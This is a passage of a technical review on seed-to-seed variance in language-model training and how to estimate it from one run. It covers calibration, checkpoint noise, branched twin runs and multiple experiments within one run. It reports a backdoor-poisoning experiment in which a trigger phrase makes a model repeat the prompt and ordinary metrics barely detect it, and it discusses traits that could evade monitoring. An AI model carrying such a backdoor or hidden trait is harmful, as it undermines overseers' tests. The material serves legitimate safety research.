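- From step 16 to 256, the distance falls sharply. The models are learning how common each token is, and they predict common tokens whatever the context.
- From step 256 to 2,000, it rises sharply as the models begin to use context, each in a somewhat different way.
- From step 2,000 onwards, it slowly falls again, at a rate that depends on the size of the model.

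The models' fit to the text improved through all four phases, including the one in which they became less alike. So a smoothly falling loss curve is not evidence that replicates are becoming more alike.

In the last phase, larger models converged faster. The smallest never really converged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The five seeds at 410 million weights included seed 3, one of the two outliers. This probably made the largest models look less alike than they otherwise would have, but larger models still converged faster.

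By the end of training, the models' predictions were close together for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of", but further apart for nouns and other content words. On rare tokens, the finished models differed more than the untrained ones had. This is possible because untrained models all spread their probability almost evenly, so their predictions start out similar. Training concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, and where examples are scarce, models with different seeds can concentrate it on different ones.

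Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, help to show how large these distances are by estimating the divergence from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts. It was about 0.1 bits per byte of text between ordinary seeds of the 410-million-weight Pythia model, and seeds 3 and 4 stood out clearly on this measure too. It ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 between Pythia models of different sizes, and its median was 0.40 between other models and their fine-tuned versions. A new seed changed average predictions less than a typical round of fine-tuning did, although it seems to have changed the pattern of attention more.

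### Whether larger models differ less

The largest Pythia replicates have 410 million weights. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights. On 11 of 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was below one percentage point. The two exceptions were small tests, with 100 and 164 questions. A developer can calculate from one run the uncertainty that comes from a benchmark's limited number of questions, and on all 13 benchmarks this uncertainty was larger than the spread between seeds.

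The finished models from these ten runs averaged 70.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. This means that none of the ten can lie more than 0.4 points from the average, so none broke down as the two Pythia runs did. This counts against outliers becoming more common with size, but ten good runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the training recipe differed from Pythia's. Madaan and colleagues also kept the order of the data fixed, which removed one source of variation.

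*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that chance differences in the starting weights or data order can swing the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights by 2% to 4%. These swings are gaps between runs, not standard deviations, so they conflict less than they seem to with the standard deviation of 0.8 points that Madaan and colleagues found on one set of science questions. Among ten runs, the gap between the best and the worst is typically about three standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.8 points corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 points.

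Narrower measurements remain less stable than averages at these sizes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the effect of briefly training models with 3 billion weights on artificial sequences before their main training. Across three seeds, this first stage raised the average test score by 1.7 to 1.9 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have reported harm or benefit.

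Some differences between seeds may even grow with model size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks how strongly Pythia models attend to the preceding token as training proceeds, and finds a wider spread between seeds in larger models. In the question-forming experiment by Zhao and colleagues, larger models trained from different seeds still learned different rules. There is good evidence that larger models differ less between seeds in their predictions of common text and their average test scores, but that evidence does not extend to every property of a model.

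### Traits that an average would hide

None of these studies measured whether a model had acquired a goal. The Pythia models learned only to predict text, without the later reinforcement learning that rewards a model for completing tasks. The largest model in *PolyPythias* is about 29 times smaller than the largest Pythia model, and frontier models are even larger.

Even at frontier size, models whose average predictions agree closely could still differ in rare but serious ways. Suppose that two models give identical predictions except in one context in 10,000, where they diverge by 10 bits, an enormous gap. Their average divergence would be only 0.001 bits per token. Ordinary Pythia seeds differ by at least a hundred times as much, so the average would not distinguish this difference from harmless ones. A developer can reasonably expect a replicate of a sound pretraining run to have similar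 average scores and to predict common text in much the same way. For a trait that appears only in unusual situations, the results on rare tokens are the closer comparison, and on those tokens the seeds ended training further apart than they began.

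## Predicting the spread of other runs from one run

The studies in the previous section measured the spread between seeds by training the other models. For ordinary test scores, one run is sometimes enough to estimate it. If a recipe has a property called calibration, the error rate of a single run predicts how often a replicate would give a different answer, and roughly how far its score would differ. Researchers worked this out between 2021 and 2024, mainly with image classifiers. Newer evidence from language models is mixed.

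### Why disagreement can equal error

Imagine running a recipe with every possible seed and giving all the finished models the same photographs to label. Some photographs will divide the models. Collect the ones that 30% of the models label "cat". If 30% of those photographs really show cats, and the percentages match in this way for every label and every share of the models, the recipe has what Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, call class-wise calibration. In symbols, for every label c and every share q,

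P(the true label is c | a share q of runs answer c) = q.

Calibration across seeds is a property of the whole set of runs. Developers more often check whether a single model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. One run is enough for that check, but passing it does not show that the recipe is calibrated across seeds.

Suppose that "cat" and "dog" are the only labels, and consider the photographs that a share q of runs label "cat". Two independent runs disagree on such a photograph with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of these photographs show cats, which a run mislabels with probability 1 − q. The rest show dogs, which a run mislabels with probability q. The average error is therefore also 2q(1 − q). Because this holds for every q, the expected disagreement between two runs over all photographs equals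 the expected error of a single run.

Jiang and colleagues proved this for any number of labels. They wanted to estimate a model's error without labelled test data, by training a second model and counting how often the two disagreed. A developer with one model and a labelled test set can use the result in reverse, predicting from the model's error rate how often a replicate would disagree with it.

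In their experiments, the average disagreement between runs was close to the average error, but not equal to it. They trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When only the starting weights varied, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When only the order of the data varied, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. In both cases, the runs agreed with each other slightly more often than with the correct labels.

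### From one error rate to a spread of scores

Calibration also links the variance of test scores across runs to the error rate. On any photograph in the group above, a run is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, depending on the true label. Either way, the variance of this yes-or-no outcome is q(1 − q), which is half the group's error rate. If errors on different test items are independent, averaging over n items divides the variance by n, so the test score has variance error/(2n).

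Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved the exact version. It applies to a calibrated recipe with two labels and a test of n items drawn independently from one distribution. The variance between runs in test error, averaged over all the test sets that might have been drawn, is

error/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × V.

"Error" is the recipe's average error rate. V is the variance between runs' true error rates, meaning the rates they would have on unlimited items from the same distribution. The first term comes from luck with the particular test items, while V comes from real differences in quality between the runs.

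With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test items, the first term is 0.0000025, and its square root is a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. If V is negligible, the scores of two runs will typically differ by about 0.22 points, or 22 items. Their answers will differ much more. Each run makes about 500 errors and they disagree on about 500 items, so they can share only about 250 errors:

| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
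|---|---|---|
| First run right | 9,250 items | 250 items |
| First run wrong | 250 items | 250 items |

The second run corrects half of the first run's errors but makes about as many new ones, so the two runs have nearly the same score.

All of this depends on V being small, and as Jordan points out, calibration puts no limit on V. Suppose, as an extreme example, that half of all seeds yield a model that is always right, the other half yield one that is always wrong, and cats and dogs are equally common. Half of the runs then label any given photograph "cat", and half of the photographs do show cats, so the recipe is perfectly calibrated. The expected error and the expected disagreement are equal, as calibration implies, at 50%. But a developer who trained one of the good models would measure an error of 0% and predict no spread.

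### Sixty thousand runs of an image classifier

To find out how large V is in practice, Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The fully trained networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

The seeds that scored best were hardly better than the others. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

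Errors on different images were also close to independent. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If those errors were independent, both images would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and they were both correct in 21.83%. If errors on all the images were independent, the standard deviation of the test scores would have been 0.145 points, just under the 0.149 that Jordan measured. From the difference, Jordan estimated that the true error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. In a further 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.118 points for the test scores and 0.034 for the true error rates.

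Jordan concludes that the variation between runs is harmless on images like those used in training, because every network performs almost equally well on them. The simple formula, error/(2n), also works in this setting. When Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in all 511 possible ways, the formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread across the resulting tasks. There is no exact formula for more than two labels. Jordan proved only that the variance is at least error/(nk), where k is the number of labels.

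The conclusion did not hold for every recipe. When Jordan stopped training after four passes through the data instead of 64, the true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so some of those networks were better than others. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test and 0.21 for the true error rate. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation on the test came from real differences between the networks. A developer who had fine-tuned the larger model once could not have learned this from the formula, because it assumes that V is negligible, and estimating V took many runs.

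### Language models depart from the formula in both directions

The ten language models with 7 billion weights described in the previous section allow a rough check of Jordan's minimum. Their average error on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 passages with four options each, was 29.9%. For that error, the minimum implies a standard deviation of at least 0.27 percentage points between calibrated runs, but the measured value was 0.12. Ten runs with the same data order give only a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were not calibrated in this sense and shared more of their errors than calibrated models would. A developer who applied the formula to one of them would have overestimated the variation between runs.

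For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, using one recipe with three seeds, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If errors were independent, the spread between seeds could be no larger than the sampling error from using a limited number of questions. The paper puts that margin at ±3.4 points, but the scores spanned 7.7.

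A single shift in a model's behaviour can change many answers at once, whereas the formula treats each error as independent. In the breakdown of the scores, the low-scoring model did much worse on logic questions, which asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two models. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.

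The three models did all reason in Greek, which was the main purpose of the training, and any one run would have been a good guide to that behaviour in the others. With only three seeds, the estimate of the spread in accuracy is very uncertain, but two of the runs alone would have shown almost no spread.

### Using checkpoints in place of seeds

Early work on deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, suggested that a developer with one run could not easily use its checkpoints to estimate how much replicates would vary. In 2019, researchers found that networks with different starting weights ended up with quite different patterns of predictions, while checkpoints from a single run remained similar.

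Fine-tuning may be different. *Trajectory ensembling for fine tuning* reports that combining checkpoints from one fine-tuning run improved results significantly, and that adding checkpoints from other runs helped little. One possible reason is that fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so they diverge less. But a small gain from adding other runs' checkpoints does not show that those runs have the same traits.

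Checkpoints do seem useful for the more limited purpose of estimating noise in test scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models with 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared the spread of scores between runs with the fluctuation of the score over the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with the starting weights, and 86% of the differences in how much they varied with the data order.

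A developer can therefore learn from one run which benchmarks are likely to be unstable across seeds. Estimating the size of the spread also requires a scale factor from repeated runs, because checkpoint noise and seed noise can be highly correlated without being equal in size. Heineman and colleagues had repeated runs only for models with 1 billion weights, but they used checkpoint noise for models with up to 32 billion, where repeating the training would have cost too much.

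Checkpoint noise also predicts the spread of runs poorly when the distribution of outcomes has two peaks, because each run fluctuates only around its own peak. The Greek models may be an example, since two of the three scored almost the same and the third scored far lower.

### What the error rate leaves out

A developer with one run cannot check whether the recipe is calibrated, because q is a share of runs. Even a few runs are not enough. When Jiang and colleagues varied the starting weights, their measure of calibration error was 0.45 with two models, 0.28 with five and 0.10 with 100. They also did not explain when a recipe will be calibrated, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this line of work still gives no conditions under which independently trained models will agree. In practice, the developer has to assume the recipe is calibrated because other recipes have been.

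That assumption is weakest on inputs unlike the training data, where the BERT copies agreed almost perfectly on one kind of HANS pair while getting 99% of them wrong. It can still hold on such inputs. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on others. For pretrained networks, disagreement stayed close to error except in three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. But a developer would need labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs to know whether disagreement was close to error on them.

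Real differences between runs also grow on inputs unlike the training data. The true error rates of the 1,000 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. That is 58 times the variance, though still a small spread in absolute terms. A network's performance on sketches also barely predicted its performance on ObjectNet, another set of unfamiliar images.

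Even where the prediction holds, it gives only the number of disagreements. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared different language models, not replicates, that all scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Any two of them disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions, and the scores did not show which ones. In the example with 10,000 items, a second run's 250 new errors might all be trivial, or a few might be dangerous.

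A run-level trait such as a goal is especially hard to predict from one run because it can affect many of a model's answers at once. If only some seeds produce the trait and it changes error rates on ordinary inputs, the difference between seeds is part of V, which a single run cannot reveal. If the trait appears only off-distribution, it does not affect V on the ordinary test, and scoring even thousands of replicates on that test would not reveal it.

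## Twin runs that differ by one change

A developer who cannot afford to repeat a whole training run can still repeat part of it by branching. The developer copies a saved checkpoint, changes one thing in one copy, trains both to the end in the same way, and compares the finished models. The change might be a different batch of data, a different setting, or a small nudge to the weights. Because the twins share everything up to the split, any later difference comes from the change. In Holland's terms, the checkpoint is the unit, and the developer sees both of its potential outcomes.

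Two copies trained in the same way can still drift apart, because the chips normally used for training do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding slightly. Researchers therefore either make the computation repeatable to the last bit or train several pairs and average the results.

### Why distance between weights misleads

Two finished models can have very different weights and still compute the same thing. The distance between their weights is the most obvious way to compare them, but it doesn't reliably measure how differently they behave. For example, a network might have one input x and two internal units. The first unit multiplies x by 3 and passes the result on with weight 1, while the second multiplies x by 1 and passes the result on with weight 2. For positive x, the output is 3x + 2x, or 5x. Swapping the two units changes all four weights and puts the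 new weights a distance of 3.2 from the old ones, but the output is still 5x.

Juneja and colleagues sorted the BERT models by loss barrier, which is the rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights. This is closer to a measure of behaviour. Two models with no barrier between them are linearly mode connected. However, swapped units can make this measure misleading too. Halfway between the small network and its swapped copy, both units multiply by 2 and pass the result on with weight 1.5, which gives 6x, a wrong output even though both original networks are right.

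*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists many such changes that don't affect a language model's output, including reordering its attention heads and rotating its internal coordinates. When Li and Shen searched for the changes that best lined up two independently trained models with 160 million weights, the barrier between the models almost vanished. A high barrier between two seeds is therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently. This is less of a problem for twins, because their units start in the same order.

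A path of low loss does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between BERT models on opposite sides of a barrier. The loss on ordinary examples hardly changed along these paths, but the models on them did badly on the misleading HANS pairs.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the experiment that later work builds on. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of images and different random alterations to them. They then measured the barrier between the finished networks, using the error rate in place of the loss, and counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points. By repeating this for many values of k, they found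 when in training this randomness stopped leading the copies to different basins.

When the copies split at the start of training, every network except the smallest had high barriers between its copies, and mixtures of the two copies did no better than random guessing. The table shows how far each network had to train before the split for its copies to stay connected.

| Network | Images | Copies stay connected from |
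|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this by training copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length from step k onwards, and the barriers were indistinguishable from the ones they had measured before. So the state of the network at the split explains the pattern. The figures in the table use test images. On training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any point they tried.

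Copies in the same basin can still differ. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment and also measures how sharply the loss curves at each point on the line between the copies. For copies that split late, the loss barely changes along the line, but the curvature varies more.

In those experiments, chance continued to act on both copies after the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed it. Both of their copies saw the same examples in the same order, so the only difference was a single nudge to the weights of one copy at the moment of the split. Some nudges imitated one extra training step, and others pointed in random directions. Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks in four ways:

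- the distance between their weights;
- the loss barrier;
- the barrier after reordering one network's units to match the other's;
- the similarity of the networks' internal activity.

For ResNet-20, changing one weight at the start was enough to create a barrier between the copies. Equally small changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and after the halfway point only very large ones, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, had any visible effect. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might have lowered them. A wider, shallower network and a slower start to training each reduced the early sensitivity, but together they did not remove it.

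Repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce the model. Unless the computation is exactly repeatable, a rounding difference in the first few steps can leave the second run with different final weights.

The sensitivity can also return when a new stage of training begins. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, nudges produced the highest barriers in the model with the most pretraining. They saw a similar pattern when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. In these fine-tuned language models, the distance between twins had little or no correlation with the barrier between them, although distance and barrier had been closely correlated in image classifiers.

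### One row of text at step 200

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed the training data, as a developer might, instead of artificially nudging the weights. Researchers usually estimate the effect of a single training example without retraining, because measuring it takes two full runs. Speck and Shepard did the full runs, training a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of web text.

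They trained four models with each of eight seeds, 32 in all, and each run took just under ten hours. Up to step 199, the four runs of a seed were identical to the last bit. Speck and Shepard verified this by computing a digest of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly differ if any bit did. At step 200 of 9,536, three of the four runs received a new row of text in place of one of the 256 rows in the batch. Each new row contained one of three passages, all 194 tokens long:

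- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training text;
- a false account of Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist whose name never appears there;
- a string of random characters.

The rest of the row was the same in all three cases. The fourth run, the twin, kept its original row. After step 200, all four runs of a seed once again trained on the same data as each other.

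To find out whether a model had learned a passage, Speck and Shepard compared the run that included the passage with the run that included the other prose passage. Fifty steps after the change, the model from the run with the Harrington passage predicted that passage better by 0.039 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of loss based on the natural logarithm, and a difference of 0.039 nats means the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average.) For the Nicol passage, the advantage was 0.044 nats. Both advantages appeared in all eight seeds, but by the end of training neither was distinguishable from zero.

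A failure to find an effect means little if the test was too weak to find it. Speck and Shepard therefore report minimum detectable effects, meaning how large a true effect would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

| Comparison at the end of training | Observed | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage on the Harrington passage | +0.0095 nats | 0.025 nats |
| Advantage on the Nicol passage | −0.0093 nats | 0.079 nats |
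| Barrier to the twin, Harrington minus Nicol | +0.0068 nats | 0.032 nats |
| Loss on unseen text, Harrington minus Nicol | −0.0004 nats | 0.0013 nats |

For the Harrington passage, the early advantage of 0.039 was well above the detectable minimum, so the test would probably have found it if it had lasted. But the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval with an upper end of almost 0.028, so as much as 70% of the early advantage could have survived. For the Nicol passage, the test would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the advantage of 0.044 even if all of it had survived. The evidence that the models lost what they had learned therefore comes mainly from the Harrington passage, and the loss may have been partial.

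The third row of the table shows the comparison that Speck and Shepard had registered in advance. They wanted to know whether the barrier was different when the training text mentioned the subject of a passage. They found no difference, but they could easily have missed a true difference of up to about a fifth of the average barrier between a changed run and its twin. With only one pair of passages, they also could not separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of truth.

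### A long way apart, with a low barrier

The changed runs ended up far from their twins, but the barriers between them were low. Speck and Shepard express both distance and barrier height as a fraction of the values between two unchanged runs with different seeds.

| Measure | Changed run and its twin | Two different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
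| Loss barrier | 0.148 nats | 4.93 nats | 3.0% |

As the advantage on the passage shrank, the distance grew from 0.4% of the seed-to-seed distance fifty steps after the change to 40.7% about halfway through training and 44.1% at the end. The distance was nearly the same whether the new row contained the true account, the false one or random characters, so a developer could tell from it that something had changed, but not what the text was about.

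Speck and Shepard conclude that the new row moved the model but kept it in the same basin. This is plausible, but neither ratio is a good measure of how differently the models behave. Different seeds arrange their units differently, which inflates the distance between them, so 44.1% is a lower bound. The different arrangements also affect the barrier. If lining up the seeds' units removed most of the barrier between them, as it did for the models that Li and Shen matched, the 3.0% would be much higher. The contrast in internal activity is milder. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity across layers ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 between a changed run and its twin, and from 0.88 to 0.99 between seeds.

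The measured effect of a change also depends on when the twins are compared. Ten steps after the change, the training losses of a changed run and its twin differed by only about 0.00007 nats. By step 300 the gap was more than a hundred times as large, and it then shrank slowly for the rest of training. Someone who had stopped both runs after ten steps would have concluded that the new row hardly mattered.

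The choice of comparison run also matters. At the end of training, the largest difference Speck and Shepard found between a changed run and its twin was on a passage that the changed run had never trained on. They attribute this to drift that all the changed runs shared. Comparing a changed run with its twin shows the full effect of replacing a row, but the developer needs a second changed run to find out how much of that effect depends on the new row's content.

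### Twins that pass the same tests

Refusing harmful requests is closer to the traits that concern a safety team. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They trained each branch on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages or discussions of harmful requests and how to correct unsafe replies, then gave all six the same instruction training. Afterwards, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

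The next stage trained every branch to favour preferred answers, again with the same data, and made them all refuse less often. Across three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and by 24.0 points in the safety branch, although a developer who tested the two models before this stage would have had no reason to prefer either.

The protection depended on the safety text coming last in pretraining. It nearly disappeared when that text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the pretraining before it. The effect also appeared in a second family of models, so it was not specific to the one OLMo checkpoint.

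### Restarting before a loss spike

Engineers were already branching training runs out of necessity in 2022, when Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Its training loss spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026). According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023), the PaLM team restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. The loss also did not spike when the team later fed the skipped batches to the model.

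Molybog and colleagues infer that the spikes came from the combination of particular data and a particular model state. The same batches did not cause a spike when the model trained on them in a different state, which suggests that the batches alone were not responsible. Skipping them helped, which suggests that the state alone was not responsible either. A third branch, restarted from the same checkpoint without skipping anything, would make the inference firmer, because small differences in computation might also make a spike disappear.

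Training a model with 375 billion weights later produced something close to this third branch. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and that the engineers resumed the run several times from a checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within a few steps. When the engineers went back further, to step 196,000, the replay passed the same point without a spike. But new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run got past the last of them only after another deeper rollback.

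Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, also found that skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike in small language models. They then trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair shared a seed and differed only in whether certain layers could learn to rescale their signals. The models with this ability had far fewer and smaller spikes. The restarts had shown how to get past a particular spike, whereas comparing the twins identified a design choice that made spikes more likely. The mechanism in the largest runs is still unknown, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists it as an open problem.

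Chen and colleagues also describe a slower failure that appears only late in a plot of the loss. They trained two models with 404 million weights each at different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. The losses were nearly identical for most of training, but then the model with the higher rate deteriorated and never recovered. In similar runs with smaller models, rounding errors in the final layer grew by orders of magnitude before the collapse. A developer who tracked those errors could have had some warning, even with only one run.

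### From one checkpoint to the whole recipe

Branching shows what would have followed from a particular checkpoint. Let f(c) be the share of branches from checkpoint c that would produce a model with the unwanted trait. The recipe's failure rate is the average of f(c) over all the checkpoints that different seeds would have reached by the same step. Training more branches from one checkpoint improves the estimate of f(c) for that checkpoint but not for any other.

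Suppose that by 20% of the way through training, half of all seeds are certain to end with the trait and the other half without it. A developer with a checkpoint from the second group could train 59 branches from it and find the trait in none of them. The earlier formula would then give an upper bound of 5% on f(c), while the recipe's failure rate is 50%.

Splitting earlier would let the branches differ more, but it would save less money. A branch from the 20% mark costs 80% as much as a new run, and a branch from the 0.5% mark costs 99.5% as much. In the image classifiers, most of the sensitivity to small changes was gone by the 0.5% mark. Even a branch from step 0 with a new data order keeps the original starting weights, so it cannot show what would have happened with different ones.

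When a developer restarts training from earlier checkpoints, what it calls one run may be the surviving path through many branches. In the first phase of training its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team recorded 83 spikes on the path that led to the final model and 184 on branches that it abandoned, counting repeats. If a developer also went back to an earlier checkpoint whenever monitoring found an unwanted trait, the surviving path would look clean however often the trait had appeared. To judge the recipe, an outsider would also need the record of the abandoned branches.

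The twins' shared past is an advantage when a decision concerns one particular model. A developer who wants to know whether a new batch of data will make that model refuse less can train it from the same checkpoint with and without the batch, and differences between seeds will not obscure the answer. It is harder to say how early the twins must branch to show whether a run could have ended with a different goal. The measurements of when training settles come mostly from image classifiers and concern basins in the ordinary loss, but two models in the same basin can still differ on unfamiliar inputs.

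## Many experiments inside one run

Every branch needs at least part of a second run. But when the question concerns something much smaller than a run, such as a document or a word, one run may be enough to estimate what a different run would have produced. A pretraining run takes in millions of documents, and a researcher can include some, leave similar ones out, and compare how well the finished model predicts the two groups. Each document is a unit in Holland's sense, so a single run provides thousands of treated and untreated units.

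### Ten experiments in one model

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights by their count, on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight chips. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. They kept the starting weights, the rest of the data and its order the same, so the original model could serve as a control.

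The experiments covered different behaviours. One added benchmark questions with their answers to measure how much this inflates test scores. Another planted canaries, marker strings that let researchers test later whether a model has memorised them. A poisoning experiment taught the model to repeat the user's prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The most elaborate experiment added texts about invented subjects, such as the history of a Martian government. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and adjusted how often they would appear. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly.

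| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in the data | Questions that appeared at different rates | Scores about 1 point too high after 4 repeats, 19 points after 144 |
| Canaries | Canaries made of rare, model-written or random tokens | The model remembered rare tokens best |
| Poisoning | Prompts with and without the trigger | The model repeated much more of the prompt with the trigger |
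| Mathematics problems, 0.09% of the data | The model and its twin | Large improvement, with a small gain on problems longer than any in training |
| Forgetting | The model and its twin | Loss on a batch fell after training on it, then drifted back towards the twin's |

The first three comparisons lie within the run, but the last two need the twin, which a developer with one frontier run does not have. Here the twin took little extra compute because the OLMo developers had already done most of its training.

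Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reached the same conclusions. They reproduced the pattern of the earlier results but not the exact numbers, so the experiments could have moderately affected one another without anyone noticing.

The model and its twin performed nearly the same on ordinary measures. Their validation losses were 2.6100 and 2.6088, and they scored 55.15% and 55.51% on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched. Bordt and Pawelczyk take this as evidence that developers can add experiments to a run with little effect on the model's overall performance. The result is less reassuring for anyone who relies on loss and test scores for monitoring, because these hardly distinguished a model with a working backdoor from one without it.

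The researchers also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights on the same experiments. The skill at mathematics problems appeared only in the models with 546 million weights or more. The skill may require a minimum size, but with one seed at each size, the result could also be luck, as it was for some of the sudden jumps that Zhao and colleagues studied.

### Testing whether experiments disturb each other

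Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are present. Checking this directly would mean training a model for every combination, or 1,024 models for ten experiments. They propose a test that takes less compute and that a developer can do before the main run. Starting from a checkpoint of an existing model, they trained for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by data from one experiment. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments to see whether that data had changed the outcomes of the others. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with the data from all of them together.

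The test can detect interference where one would expect it. When the researchers applied it to benchmarks, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no such effects among nine of their own experiments, and tests on models with 7 and 13 billion weights gave the same result. They could not test the tenth experiment because it required a model that had never seen certain texts, and the checkpoint had already seen them.

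A hundred steps is a thousandth of the full run, so the test could miss interactions that build up slowly, as the distance between the weights of Speck and Shepard's twins did.

### Change over time as a control

Bordt and Pawelczyk chose what to insert, whereas Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) worked with finished Pythia models. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, they asked how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. They could not observe how well the same model would have predicted the text without that training.

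The obvious estimate compares trained texts with held-out texts at the end of the run. It goes wrong if the two groups differed from the start, for instance because the developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, compares changes instead. The researcher records the average log-probability of a group of texts just before the model trains on them, and again at a later checkpoint. The held-out texts supply the change that would have happened anyway over the same period, and the researcher subtracts it:

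[Y_c(trained) − Y_{g−1}(trained)] − [Y_c(held out) − Y_{g−1}(held out)].

Here Y is the average log-probability, g is the step at which the model trains on the texts, and c is the later checkpoint. Suppose the average rises from −4,600 to −4,500 nats for the trained texts and from −4,700 to −4,610 for the held-out texts. The changes are 100 and 90 nats, so memorisation accounts for the difference of 10 nats. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have given 110 nats.

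The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. Nobody can observe this directly, but comparing their trends before step g is a partial check.

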